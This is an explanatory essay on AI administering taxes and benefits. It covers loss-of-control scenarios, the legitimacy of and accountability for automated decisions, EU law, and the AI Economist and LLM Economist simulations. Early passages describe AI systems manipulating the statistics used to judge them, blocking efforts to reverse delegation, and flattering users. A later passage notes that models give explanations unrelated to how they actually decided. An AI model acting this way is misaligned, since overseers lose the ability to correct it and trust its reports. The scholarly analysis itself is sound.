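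The ministry would also come to depend on the agents' speed. A caseworker who reviews 20 cases a day handles about 400 a month, so monthly reviews of ten million households would take 25,000 caseworkers. If the agents adjust payments every week, matching them by hand would take about 100,000. Yearly reviews would need only about 2,100, but a household that lost its income could wait months for help. The ministry would have adopted rules that only a fast system can apply, so taking back control would mean changing the rules too. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI risk, Christiano describes the extreme case, in which people have delegated most work to a vast number of AI systems and have no other way to get it done, and the systems could block any attempt to reverse the change.

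Competition puts less direct pressure on the ministry, because no rival pays the same households, but it does affect the taxes that fund the transfers. If one country requires people to check the work of automated firms and its neighbour does not, some firms may move, taking tax revenue with them. Catalini and colleagues argue that companies have a private incentive to use AI whose work nobody has verified, because they keep the gains while society shares the risk. An agreement between countries could remove much of this pressure, but it would not bring back retired caseworkers.

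Some groups would gain from leaving the system as it is. Clarke cites Facebook, which spent $17 million lobbying the US government in 2019, when regulators were considering new rules. The ministry's software supplier would have a similar motive to oppose a return to manual work. So would households that receive too much because of an error in the formula, since correcting it would cut their income.

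The hardest obstacle to detect is an AI that shapes the information people use to judge it. Christiano imagines investors whose advisers manipulate them into believing that their money is changing the world. The ministry would face a similar danger if the system that paid the transfers also compiled the hardship statistics. The carbon levy's faulty meter erred by a constant amount, but here the errors would tend to grow wherever they improved the system's score. As in the levy, a second AI might miss the same errors, so the ministry would need an outside check, such as a household survey whose organisers could force a correction.

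In Clarke's account, competition, lobbying and uncertainty explain why people delay a correction, while dependence and opposition could make the loss of control permanent. Clarke's historical examples are better evidence for dependence than for the claim that people can lose control without an enemy. Farming arguably made human life worse, but it persisted because it was productive and people lost the skills of hunting and gathering. In New Zealand, each Māori chief needed guns to keep up with the others, and trade with the British brought real benefits at first. These sensible trades began the loss of control, but a hostile power completed it through manipulation, confiscation and conflict. Governments have shut down automated benefit systems, but none that provided most of a population's income.

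### Income payments or ownership

Redistribution can leave people better off and still weaken their bargaining power with the state. Suppose a state collects $100 billion a year, including $60 billion in taxes on wages. A strike that halves wages for a month costs it $2.5 billion in revenue. If AI then takes over most work and wage taxes bring in only $4 billion a year, the same strike costs less than $170 million. Citizens who live on transfers can still vote, but refusing to work would put little financial pressure on the state.

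Kulveit and colleagues therefore doubt that redistribution is enough, because it makes people's livelihoods depend on the state just as the state needs them less. They compare this to rentier states, which live more on income from resources such as oil than on taxes from their citizens' work. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue that governments should tax AI early, before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens.

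The paper wrongly lists Saudi Arabia and Oman alongside Venezuela as countries where most people live in abject poverty. The two still illustrate the concern about power, because their governments provide extensive benefits but give citizens little say. Norway also has great oil wealth, but it was a democracy long before it found the oil. This supports the paper's advice to settle the rules early, though it also shows that resource income does not by itself end democratic control.

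Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compare ways of sharing income in an economy where AI and robots can do almost all work. They rank them by how much control each gives people over capital, the machines and companies that produce the income:

| Arrangement | What people receive | How they can influence the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | A regular cash payment | By voting for the politicians who tax and regulate firms |
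| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends from shares that the state owns | Through the state, which also votes as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | By casting shareholder votes themselves |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Shares or equipment that the owner can shut down | By stopping production, much as a strike does |

A parliament could cut a basic income of $20,000 a year in its next budget. A person with $400,000 in shares that return 5% has the same income, but the state would have to tax or seize property to remove it. Dividends also continue if the company moves abroad, whereas a government may lose the power to tax it. Trammell and Ho include kill switches mainly to show what the strongest form of control would look like, and they acknowledge the immense risks of building destruction devices into essential equipment.

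People who own shares still depend on the state, because courts and police protect shares as well as pensions. Shareholders also have little control if they let an AI adviser choose their investments and cast their votes. They could end up like Christiano's investors, wealthy on paper but unable to tell whether their instructions have any effect.

Trammell and Ho also take seriously the argument that payments would be enough. Rich countries already make large, lasting transfers to elderly, disabled and destitute people whose labour has little market value. This precedent is encouraging but imperfect, because an economy run by AI would have fewer workers with a reason to support the payments. Today, most pensioners once worked and most workers expect to become pensioners. People could use cash payments to buy shares, but the case for giving them shares directly is stronger if many would save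 too little, or if wide ownership protects everyone from a few very powerful owners.

### Would people really lose control?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (Davidson, 2025) argues that people would keep their wealth even if they lost their wages. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax them heavily and give the money to people. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal analysis of companies run by AI, says that a human owner would not be inclined to let such a company spend its assets on the AI's own aims.

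Legal ownership can survive the loss of power. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, though the king does not set the taxes or decide how to spend them. But English kings lost that power through conflict. Parliament defeated and executed Charles I, and opponents later drove James II from the throne, so this history is poor evidence that owners would give up control through inattention, without a struggle.

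Davidson thinks AI is more likely to concentrate power among a few people than to disempower everyone. The difference may not matter much to a household with neither a job nor capital, because in both cases its income depends on decisions it cannot influence. His objection therefore counts against the claim that all of humanity loses control, but most of the concern about redistribution remains.

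Davidson also asks why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would let themselves lose power if honest, highly capable AI advisers warned them. These people deal with one another repeatedly, so each could punish a rival who broke an agreement. In notes he calls "very rough", Davidson guesses that a scenario in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

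David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, disagrees about advisers. According to Wilbin's summary of an interview, he thinks ordinary competition would create a race to the bottom even if everyone had a perfectly aligned personal AI. An adviser can warn a minister that delegating further is dangerous, but the minister may still delegate if a rival state will do so anyway. The disagreement is largely about whether a few powerful people could make and keep a bargain.

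In a version of the scenario that Davidson finds more plausible, AI companies compete by selling assistants that flatter their users and play down long-term dangers, and the people who insist on honest assistants become a shrinking minority. This version needs AI that is somewhat misaligned but doesn't seek power. Davidson doubts that AI would stay that way, because people would also set millions of AI systems to work on alignment. He adds that a slow process gives people time to understand it and respond. Christiano is less confident that people would get enough warning, because a society that deals well with small failures might not see a medium-sized one before one it can't recover from.

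Past automation gives some grounds for optimism, since displaced workers found other jobs and governments kept the power to regulate. Kulveit and colleagues respond that earlier machines took over particular tasks, so employers and states still needed people for the rest, whereas AI may compete with people at nearly everything. Their argument is weaker if large areas of work still require people, because those workers would keep some of the bargaining power they lose in the scenario.

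Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, treat technology as the main force in history and leave out organised resistance. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight over new technologies, so a trend may slow, split or reverse. Christiano and Critch include public demands for reform, but in their stories the demands come too late or lack direction. A benefits ministry would have a much better chance of changing course if protests began while it still had experienced caseworkers and the state still needed the protesters' work.

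## Who may hold the power and who answers for it: arguments from philosophy and law

Suppose a benefits ministry delegates decisions to an AI but avoids the problems in the risk scenarios, because it keeps its caseworkers and parliament can switch the system off. People could still ask what gives the AI the right to decide what they pay and receive, and who answers for its mistakes.

A hypothetical case helps to test the answers. An AI sets the taxes and transfers of every household in a country each month. Independent surveys show that poverty has halved, and auditors find that similar households get similar treatment. In March the AI cuts the payment to Rosa, a single mother of two, from $600 to $430. When she asks why, nobody can give her a reason she can understand.

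### The case from good results

The simplest defence of the AI is that it works. Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, sets out an argument that the philosopher David Estlund formulated about rule by experts, and notes that people might favour algorithms on similar grounds. Applied to Rosa's case, it runs as follows:

1. Some outcomes, such as less poverty, are good whatever procedure produces them, and people should judge public decisions by those outcomes.
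2. The AI achieves these outcomes more reliably than officials do.
3. A procedure is more likely to be legitimate if the best performer has most or all of the authority.
4. The AI should therefore have most or all of the authority.

The claim about performance may well be true of some tax work. Danaher notes that understaffed revenue agencies miss connections between pools of financial data, and that algorithms can find them. Automation might also be fairer. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that it can protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias, though Danaher warns that programmers can write the same bias into the code.

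Most of the dispute is over whether performing best gives the performer authority. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) applies to AI a more careful version of that idea from the philosopher Joseph Raz. On Raz's view, an authority is legitimate when obeying it helps people act on reasons they already have. If Rosa's richer neighbours already have a duty to help poor families, and the AI's tax bills lead them to do it better than their own judgement would, the AI has a claim to their obedience. They need only judge its record, not understand its calculations, much as people judge a central bank by inflation.

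For this to work, they must be able to judge the record without relying on the AI. Rosa's country has independent surveys, but someone also has to estimate how much poverty there would have been otherwise. Rost points out that a vastly more capable system could change the economy so much that this comparison becomes very difficult, even if the system did not also shape the statistics, as it does in the risk scenarios. The argument from results is therefore most persuasive for narrow tasks whose outcomes outsiders can measure.

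### The right to decide

Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) argue in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* that good performance does not confer any authority. Suppose you invest well and care about a friend who spends on impulse. You would manage your friend's money better, but you have no right to take over the accounts. Fairness and accuracy concern how someone uses power, and reducing poverty is a purpose for using it, but none of these justifies a particular decision-maker having that power.

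The comparison is weaker for taxes than for savings. Your friend can manage without you, but Rosa cannot set her own taxes and transfers, so somebody must decide for her. Her complaint therefore has to be that she did not have an equal say in who decides. Stone and Mittelstadt reach a similar position after comparing three possible grounds of authority.

Consent must be informed and voluntary, but a household cannot choose another tax authority. Binns (2018) explains in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* that public reason requires people to justify common rules on grounds that all reasonable people share. Public reason can support equality before the law, but Stone and Mittelstadt think it cannot settle more detailed choices. For example, a stricter fraud check stops more false claims but also more honest ones, and reasonable people disagree about the right balance.

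Democratic authorisation handles disagreement better, because people who want different outcomes can still have equal influence over who decides and within what limits. They do not have to settle technical questions. For example, parliaments authorise and restrict insurers without setting each premium. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that richer citizens have more influence in practice, so they treat legitimacy as a matter of degree.

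Good results can still justify using power that nobody had a right to. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of apartheid South Africa, whose government was illegitimate but could justifiably enforce the law against murder. By the same reasoning, a new government might keep an unauthorised payment system running for a time, because stopping it would leave families like Rosa's without income.

A ministry's existing authority may not cover its new software. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that when outside experts start to make policy choices, automation creates a new power relationship that needs its own justification. Suppose parliament orders the ministry to reduce poverty, defined for a single adult as an income below $1,000 a month, and leaves a contractor to decide how much to add for children. If each child counts as 0.3 of an adult, the poverty line for Rosa and her two children is $1,600.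 If each counts as 0.5, it is $2,000. The contractor's engineers would be making a decision about redistribution that voters never authorized them to make.

Erman and Furendal (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance*, conclude that handing certain kinds of decisions to AI would damage political legitimacy. Their shorter essay, *On the Normative Importance of the Distinction* (2023), explains which ones. Citizens directly authorise some bodies, such as parliaments, to set society's goals, and those bodies give limited mandates to others, such as welfare agencies. Erman and Furendal see no objection in principle to an agency using AI to decide welfare claims under existing law, and they think an AI could perhaps hold a mandate itself. They argue that it could not replace parliament, because democracy is partly a way for people to set their common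 goals as equals.

Voters might elect an AI, as they now elect representatives. Erman and Furendal reply that this assumes an agenda already exists, when setting the agenda is the people's job. Human representatives also shape the agenda once in office, so the reply needs some support. One difference is that a citizen who dislikes the agenda can now try to change it by joining a party or standing for election, which would not be possible under an AI ruler. On this view, an AI may apply a tax formula within limits but may not choose it.

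### Reasons nobody can follow

Suppose parliament did choose the formula and give the AI a mandate. Rosa still has no explanation for the cut. Danaher argues that this too threatens legitimacy:

1. Legitimate public decision-making must allow people to take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits how far people can do either.
3. Growing reliance on algorithms therefore threatens legitimate decision-making.

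Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean a system in which algorithms structure and limit people's part in decisions, with or without a human in charge. His example is Amazon warehouses where software assigns each item to wherever there is space. Everyone knows the purpose is efficiency, but workers cannot find anything without the software's directions.

Danaher, using the example of an algorithm that looks for tax evaders, argues that a state that coerces people as moral equals must let them examine and criticise the factors it relies on, though not every technical detail. Knowing that the system reduces poverty would therefore not be enough for Rosa. He doubts that designers will build systems simple enough for this, because of secrecy laws, machine learning and the way programs build on one another. Human review might not help either, since Rosa would then depend on the few experts who understood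 the system. Danaher accepts that she already depends on experts, because few people can follow a whole tax code, but he regards this as a compromise that societies should reduce where they can.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (Volkov, 2025) objects to Danaher that opacity destroys legitimacy only by leading to violations of the public's rights and of obligations owed to them. Algorithms do not seem to have such obligations in the relevant sense, and Volkov concludes that critics of rule by algorithm need new arguments. In Rosa's case, though, a ministry uses the algorithm. It owes her a chance to contest the cut whatever software it uses, so she can direct her complaint at the ministry.

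Whether anyone could meet that complaint depends on why the reasons are missing. Rost distinguishes opacity, where people lack access to a system's reasoning or the tools to interpret it, from incomprehensibility, where the reasoning exceeds what human minds can follow. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending, is only opaque, because it is a simple statistical model that its developer kept as a trade secret. In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consult it in sentencing, provided they received warnings about its limits. Disclosure or better research could remove opacity, but no amount of access would make an incomprehensible decision clear to Rosa.

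Rost thinks political theory has no answer yet to incomprehensible rule, because its standards depend on rulers and ruled having roughly comparable minds. Rost answers the objection that democratic standards are bound to condemn any superhuman ruler by arguing that existing bodies get mixed results under the same standards. Central banks do well on accountability, while COMPAS does badly on legitimacy. This shows that the standards are not biased against experts in general, but it will not persuade someone who cares only about outcomes.

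Redistribution may not require decisions that people can't understand. An AI could search through millions of possible tax and benefit schedules and propose one, which parliament could enact and an ordinary program could apply. Rosa would learn that her payment fell by $170 because she earned $340 more and the schedule reduces payments by 50 cents for each extra dollar earned. Members of parliament might not fully understand why the AI preferred that schedule, but they could study its effects and reject it. This approach would forgo any gains from adjusting payments to each household in ways that can't be written into a schedule.

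Where explaining each decision is not feasible, Abiri (2026) suggests in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that a government could instead publish stable principles for the system, send a short plain-language letter with each serious decision and offer an impartial review. Abiri also wants the rules to come from bodies that people already accept as lawmakers, in forms they know how to use.

Abiri uses "legitimacy" as sociologists do, to mean the public's belief that someone exercises power rightfully. That belief can be mistaken. Abiri cites research in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang, who found that legal form alone, without guaranteed rights or independent courts, made people see even online censorship as more legitimate. A courteous letter might similarly lead Rosa to accept an unjust cut. The second look protects her only if the reviewer can find out what went wrong and restore the money.

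### Who answers for a mistake

Suppose the cut was a mistake. The AI had learned from past records that families often earn more soon after moving house. Rosa had moved, so the AI reduced her payment in advance, but her income stayed the same. No programmer wrote that rule, and no official knew about it.

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" created by machines that keep learning in use. He argued that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can know enough about it and control it. The maker and operator of a learning machine may be unable to do either, so some of its actions could cause harm for which nobody is responsible.

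The main reply is that someone was responsible for the earlier choice to use the system. The ministry could not foresee this error, but it could foresee that a learning system would make some errors. The law can make the ministry answerable in advance through strict liability, which requires a person or organisation to compensate for harm even if they took reasonable care. Rosa can then get the $170 a month and the corrected record she needs without proving that anyone deserves blame.

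*Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, 2026) argues that accountability should attach to the design and authorisation of a system. By the time an official reviews the system's output, other people have fixed its objectives, data and trade-offs. Santoro calls relying on such late review the "oversight fallacy". In his hypothetical example, a city lets a management platform set its own intermediate goals, and investment gradually shifts towards neighbourhoods that already do well. Each decision meets the stated objectives, so a reviewer finds nothing clearly wrong.

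Santoro proposes that governments decide in advance what a system may optimise, which data it may use, and when it must pause for human review or retraining. He also distinguishes administrative errors, such as poor calibration, from political ones, such as failing to settle how much equality matters compared with efficiency. A government could use that distinction to divide responsibility. In Rosa's case, the head of the agency would answer for the false inference from her move, and the minister would answer for letting the AI cut payments based on predictions.

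Strict liability deters governments less than it deters companies. A ministry pays compensation out of taxes, so its officials lose nothing personally and the victims help fund their own refunds. Money also comes too late if Rosa has already lost her home. A named minister who must approve the objective, publish the error rate and defend both in parliament would have more reason to prevent mistakes.

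### Lessons from administrative law

Legislatures have long given power to bodies that know more than they do. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks to American administrative law, the rules that govern public agencies, for guidance on delegating to AI. Congress creates agencies because it lacks their expertise, and then has to control them while knowing less than they do. An agency may drift from its purpose, for example because the industry it regulates gains influence over it. Caputo writes about using AI to govern AI, but the same principal–agent problem arises when AI administers taxes and benefits.

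Administrative law first limits what the legislature can delegate. Congress must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and it must delegate questions of major importance explicitly. An order to apply a given schedule and spend no more than $60 billion would leave an AI far less discretion than an order to "make incomes fair", which would give it almost no guidance. Caputo adds that people might keep some decisions for themselves or closely direct them, such as decisions about using autonomous AI in the military. Setting tax rates would be another natural candidate.

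Courts then check how the agency reached its decision. Judges often cannot tell whether a technical decision is correct, but they can ask whether the agency gave reasons, considered all the evidence and followed the required procedure. A demanding form of this check is called "hard look" review. The agency must give its true reasons and cannot make up better ones afterwards. A judge in Rosa's case could ask whether the system took account of her latest payslip without redoing its economic analysis.

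The public also takes part. Before making a rule, an agency usually publishes a proposal and considers the comments it receives, a process called notice and comment. This gives people a chance to object and brings in local knowledge that the agency lacks, such as that many families move because they have lost a job. People who face individual decisions also have procedural rights, including the right to a fair hearing.

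Caputo would combine these controls with real freedom to act, since constant intervention would waste the agency's expertise. In one of his examples, an AI does the technical work of proposing a safety threshold, and an accountable person may make the final decision. In another, an AI allocates a company's resources for safety testing, but people must approve very large shifts. A benefits ministry could likewise let small changes through but require a person's approval for any cut above 20%. That rule would have stopped Rosa's 28% cut until someone looked at it.

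The right amount of freedom is hard to settle even for human agencies. For 40 years American courts generally deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law it administered. The Supreme Court ended this practice in 2024, and Caputo describes that decision as a judgement that agencies had too much autonomy and too little oversight.

The analogy is weakest on the requirement to give true reasons. A court can question officials and read their emails, but a language model can produce a fluent explanation that has little to do with how it reached its decision. Caputo hopes that studying the inner workings of AI and monitoring the reasoning models write out will eventually provide better evidence of their motives than courts have for officials. Rost is more cautious, noting that current methods can identify individual features inside a model but do not explain its decisions.

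Overseeing an agency also requires the ability to judge its work. Legislators with economists on their staff can compare inflation with the central bank's target, question the governor and appoint a replacement. If the bank's reasoning is obscure, the other checks still work. Rost argues that an AI far more capable than its overseers would weaken all of these checks at once, because each requires the overseers to evaluate the AI's performance. The threat of replacement also gives a governor who fears for a career a personal reason to do well, which an AI would not have.

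Speed is a further difficulty, because notice and comment takes months, and an AI that revised its rules every week would have changed them again before the first comments arrived. Parliament could solve this by freezing the rules between reviews. Administrative law is therefore a good guide for an AI that applies a published schedule, but a poor one for a planner like Parson's Max, which would continually recalculate taxes across the whole economy.

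### The law in the European Union

European law already restricts decisions that software makes alone. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to such a decision if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. Danaher discusses an earlier version of this rule, from a 1995 directive.

Article 22 of the GDPR has exceptions for contracts, for explicit consent, and for decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Tax and benefit offices mostly need the last of these. Germany, for example, lets its tax offices issue assessments automatically when nothing in the case calls for an official's attention. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, Article 22 guarantees the person human intervention and a chance to contest the decision. When a government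 relies on legislation, that legislation sets the safeguards, although the GDPR's preamble recommends the same ones.

An organisation cannot escape the rule just by having someone else make the final decision after the software. In the SCHUFA case, a woman in Germany was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply to a benefits office that almost always follows a fraud score.

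In a 2025 case about the credit company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that people can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles used to reach an automated decision about them, and that a complex formula is not enough. A ministry that could tell Rosa nothing about her cut would struggle to comply.

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Organisations that use them must assign overseers with the necessary training and authority, though these overseers may still miss errors. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as benefit decisions, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery (The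 National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

The two laws cover redistribution much better than they cover carbon taxes or sanctions on firms:

| Decision | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act's high-risk duties |
|---|---|---|
| Granting, cutting or reclaiming an essential benefit | Applies if software decides alone | Apply from December 2027 |
| Setting a person's income tax | Applies if software decides alone | Tax assessment is not on the list |
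| Choosing a person for a tax audit | Applies if software decides alone and the effect is serious enough | Administrative tax work is generally not on the list |
| Charging a company a carbon tax | Does not protect companies | Carbon taxation is not on the list |
| Fining a company or barring it from public contracts | Does not protect companies | Administrative sanctions on companies are not on the list |

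The AI Act also leaves out programs that only carry out rules written by people, whereas Article 22 covers automated decisions of any kind. If an ordinary program applied a schedule enacted by parliament, Rosa would have the GDPR's protection but not the AI Act's. The Act does list AI that helps judges interpret facts and apply the law, so its duties would apply to such a system in a court hearing a tax appeal, but probably not to an appeals agent inside the tax office. A company that ran the plant in the carbon levy would therefore have a right to human review of its bill only if the tax law itself granted one.

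## Simulations in which an AI sets taxes

Researchers have let AI search for good tax schedules in simulated economies, where a bad tax harms nobody. The founding work is *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), from the software company Salesforce and Harvard University. The team published two revised versions under the same main title, one in 2021 and one in the journal *Science Advances* in 2022.

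### A small economy with taxes

The simulated world is a grid of 25 by 25 squares with four workers, or 40 by 40 with ten. Workers walk around collecting wood and stone, which they can sell to one another for up to ten coins a unit. They can also use one unit of each to build a house, which earns more coins for more skilled workers. In the 2020 version, the least skilled worker earned 11.3 coins per house and the most skilled 22.2. Each run lasts 1,000 time steps, divided into ten tax years.

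The workers learn by reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to raise a numerical reward. Their reward is a measure of wellbeing:

utility = (C^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − L

Here C is the worker's coins after tax and L is the labour spent so far. The constant η, set at 0.23, makes each extra coin worth slightly less than the one before. The less skilled workers learned to gather and sell materials, while the most skilled learned to buy them and build, although nobody had programmed the workers to specialise.

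A planner, which also learns, sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets at the start of each tax year. It can choose rates from 0% to 100% in steps of five percentage points. Everyone faces the same schedule, and the simulation shares the revenue equally among the workers. The planner can observe the workers' incomes, possessions and trades, but not their skill.

Zheng and colleagues trained planners on two different social welfare functions. The first multiplies equality by productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins, and equality is:

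equality = 1 − (N / (N − 1)) × Gini coefficient

where N is the number of workers. The adjustment makes equality exactly 0 when one worker owns everything. The second function adds up the workers' utilities but weights each by the inverse of income, so a worker with 10 coins counts ten times as much as one with 100.

### Training the workers and the planner together

Training is unstable because each side's best choice depends on what the other does, and both keep changing. A worker may learn to build houses under a low tax, then find that building no longer pays when the tax rises. If output falls, the planner may not be able to tell whether the tax is too high or the workers have not learned their jobs yet.

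The researchers solved this by introducing the difficulties in stages. Workers first practised without taxes, while the penalty for labour rose gradually, because beginners who face the full penalty for moving around, and earn almost nothing from it, learn to stand still. The researchers then introduced taxes, with a maximum rate that rose from 10% to 100%. During this period they also used entropy regularisation, which rewards a system for varying its choices. This pushed the planner to set highly random rates, so that workers learned to respond to any schedule. The planner began to optimise only as this reward was reduced, and it failed to improve when the reward was reduced too quickly.

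The main phase of training lasted a billion time steps, or ten million tax years. A real government could not train a planner by trying random tax rates on its population, so the planner would have to learn mostly from simulations and past data.

### The Saez formula

The main benchmark is a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It gives the best marginal tax rate, the rate on the next dollar earned, at each income. Suppose a government slightly raises the rate on income around $50,000. Everyone who earns more than that pays a little extra, and the government can redistribute the money. But people who earn about $50,000 now keep less of each additional dollar, so some of them earn less and pay less tax. At the best rate, the gain from redistributing the extra money equals the loss from people earning less.

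In symbols, the rate at income z is:

τ(z) = (1 − G(z)) / (1 − G(z) + α(z) × e(z))

- G(z) is the average weight that the social welfare function gives to a dollar held by people who earn more than z, if the average for the whole population is 1.
- α(z) compares the number of people at income z with the number above it. It equals z × f(z) / (1 − F(z)), where f(z) is the density of people at z and 1 − F(z) is the share who earn more.
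- e(z) is the elasticity, the percentage by which income rises when the share of it that people keep after tax rises by 1%.

Taking a dollar from each person above z and sharing it among everyone produces a gain of (1 − F) × (1 − G). The lost revenue from people near z is z × f × e × τ / (1 − τ). Setting the two equal and solving for τ gives the formula.

If G is 0.4, α is 2 and the elasticity is 0.25, the best rate is about 55%. If people respond twice as strongly, it falls to about 38%. Economists can try to measure the elasticity, but G is a judgement about whose money matters more. If a dollar counts the same whoever holds it, G is 1 and the best rate is zero, however unequal incomes are.

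Measuring the elasticity is difficult even in a simulation. In the four-worker economy, Zheng and colleagues estimated it at about 0.87 with a standard statistical method, but the formula produced the best results when they set the elasticity to about 3. With the values of G and α above, the formula would give a tax rate of 26% for an elasticity of 0.87 and 9% for an elasticity of 3.

They attribute much of the gap to trade between workers, because the formula assumes that one person's response to a tax does not affect anyone else. When the planner raised the rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins, the two least skilled workers lost income, even though they never earned that much, because the most skilled worker bought less wood and stone from them and prices fell.

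### What the planner achieved

The researchers first tested the planner in a simpler economy where the formula's assumptions hold. A hundred workers each chose their hours once and did not trade. Without being given the formula, the planner arrived at nearly the same tax schedule and a similar level of welfare, which is good evidence that the training method works.

Zheng and colleagues reported in 2020 that, in the economy with trade, the planner scored 16% higher than the Saez formula on equality times productivity. Equality was 47% higher and output 11% lower than with no taxes. The later versions report a smaller advantage over the formula, of 12% with four workers and 8.6% with ten. On the income-weighted measure, the advantage was 8% with four workers and 2% with ten.

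Part of the decline is probably due to a fairer comparison. In 2020 the researchers estimated the elasticity statistically, but later they searched for the value that gave the formula its best score. The later figures are therefore the better guide.

In the four-worker economy, the learned schedule set the highest rates on income between 39 and 160 coins and the lowest on the ranges on either side, 9 to 39 and 160 to 510. It was therefore neither progressive (rates rise with income) nor regressive (rates fall). At the simulation's scale of $1,000 per coin, someone earning $100,000 would pay a higher rate on the next dollar than someone earning $300,000. Zheng and colleagues say that such schedules cannot be explained intuitively. Voters could easily read the seven rates, but a finance minister would have little besides the planner's score to justify them to parliament.

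Some workers learned to reduce their taxes by alternating between years of high and low income. Suppose the rate is 50% on the first 100 coins and 20% above that. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 coins in tax, while one who earns nothing in the first year and 200 coins in the second pays 70. This is tax gaming rather than evasion, because workers in the simulation cannot hide income. The planner lost revenue to this gaming but still collected more than the other tax systems. Workers did not do this under a version of the US federal schedule, where rates rise with income and uneven earnings are therefore taxed more.

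### A test with people

The 2020 version also includes an experiment with people in the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Groups of four played a five-minute game under each of four tax systems: no tax, the US schedule, the Saez schedule and a learned one. Each player received $5 plus a bonus of up to $10 that rose with after-tax income and fell with labour. The researchers removed trading because they could not design a usable interface for it. They also cut the income thresholds to a third because people earned less than the AI workers.

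In the first batch, with 58 participants and 51 usable games, the learned schedule did about as well as the Saez schedule on equality times productivity and significantly better than no tax. In the second, with 51 participants and 60 usable games, it scored significantly higher than all three alternatives on income-weighted welfare. But people behaved differently from the AI workers. Some blocked others from reaching wood and stone or trapped them in corners.

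The experiment shows that a tax schedule learned from AI workers can suit people playing a similar game. The learned rates stayed fixed throughout, so it did not test a planner in charge of people. The researchers had also chosen the schedule from several candidates after finding that planners with more random rates transferred less well.

### Choosing the objective

The planner's success depends on which welfare formula defines success. Suppose four workers earn 10, 30, 60 and 140 coins when everyone pays a flat tax of 20% and shares the revenue equally. If the tax rises to 40%, workers keep 60% of their earnings instead of 80%. Assume that each responds by earning a quarter less, which is an elasticity of 1. After tax and redistribution, they have:

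| | 20% tax | 40% tax |
|---|---|---|
| Poorest worker | 20 | 22.5 |
| Second poorest | 36 | 31.5 |
| Second richest | 60 | 45 |
| Richest worker | 124 | 81 |
| Total coins | 240 | 180 |
| Equality | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Equality × total coins | 128 | 117 |

The 20% tax scores higher on equality multiplied by productivity, but the 40% tax scores higher if only the poorest worker's income counts, a standard associated with the philosopher John Rawls. Both standards favour equality, but the poorest worker's gain of 2.5 coins justifies the second poorest's loss of 4.5 only under the second standard.

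The product also contains a judgement that an extra coin for the richest worker has no value. For four workers, the product equals 2 times the poorest worker's coins, plus 4/3 times the second poorest's, plus 2/3 times the second richest's. A legislator might support "balancing equality and productivity" without realising that the formula leaves out the richest worker's coins.

A similar reversal occurred in the simulations. The Saez schedule always scored higher than the US schedule on income-weighted welfare, but often lower on equality times productivity, especially with ten workers.

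### Language models as taxpayers and planners

Newer simulations replace the trained workers with language models, which can play people with different jobs and opinions. In *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025), copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, act as a planner and up to 100 workers. The researchers drew the workers' skills and backgrounds from US census data. One worker, for example, is a 32-year-old entrepreneur who sees high taxes as a punishment for success. Workers choose to work between 0 and 100 hours a week. Each tax year, the planner can move the rate in each of the seven US income brackets by up to 20 percentage points. The models learn without retraining, from a record of earlier choices and results that the simulation adds to their instructions.

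In one version, workers lose utility if they are dissatisfied with the tax system. One simulated entrepreneur earning about $180,000 was satisfied because it would keep 68% of its next dollar, above its target of 65%, and paid about 22% of its income in tax, below its limit of 25%. The political attitudes that the researchers wrote for the characters therefore affect which tax schedule scores best, and the planner might have found a different schedule if the characters had minded taxes less.

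In that version, welfare was 93% higher under the planner's schedule than under US tax rates. According to the paper's summary, the planner also improves on the Saez approach, but the detailed results show the opposite. Welfare under a Saez schedule that Karten and colleagues tuned to the simulation was 114% higher than under US rates, and another Saez schedule also beat the planner in a simpler test with three brackets. They found the Saez schedules by adjusting the planner's, so the results support using the two methods together.

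Karten and colleagues also let the workers elect the planner every tax year, after candidates had published their tax proposals. In a society of three, two workers repeatedly elected each other and kept their own utility high, while the third had about 25% less. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare changed abruptly or gradually depending on who won. The elections authorised each planner but did not protect the minority, which would need separate rights. Because the voters were language models, experiments in which people voted on redistribution rules are better evidence of what people would accept.

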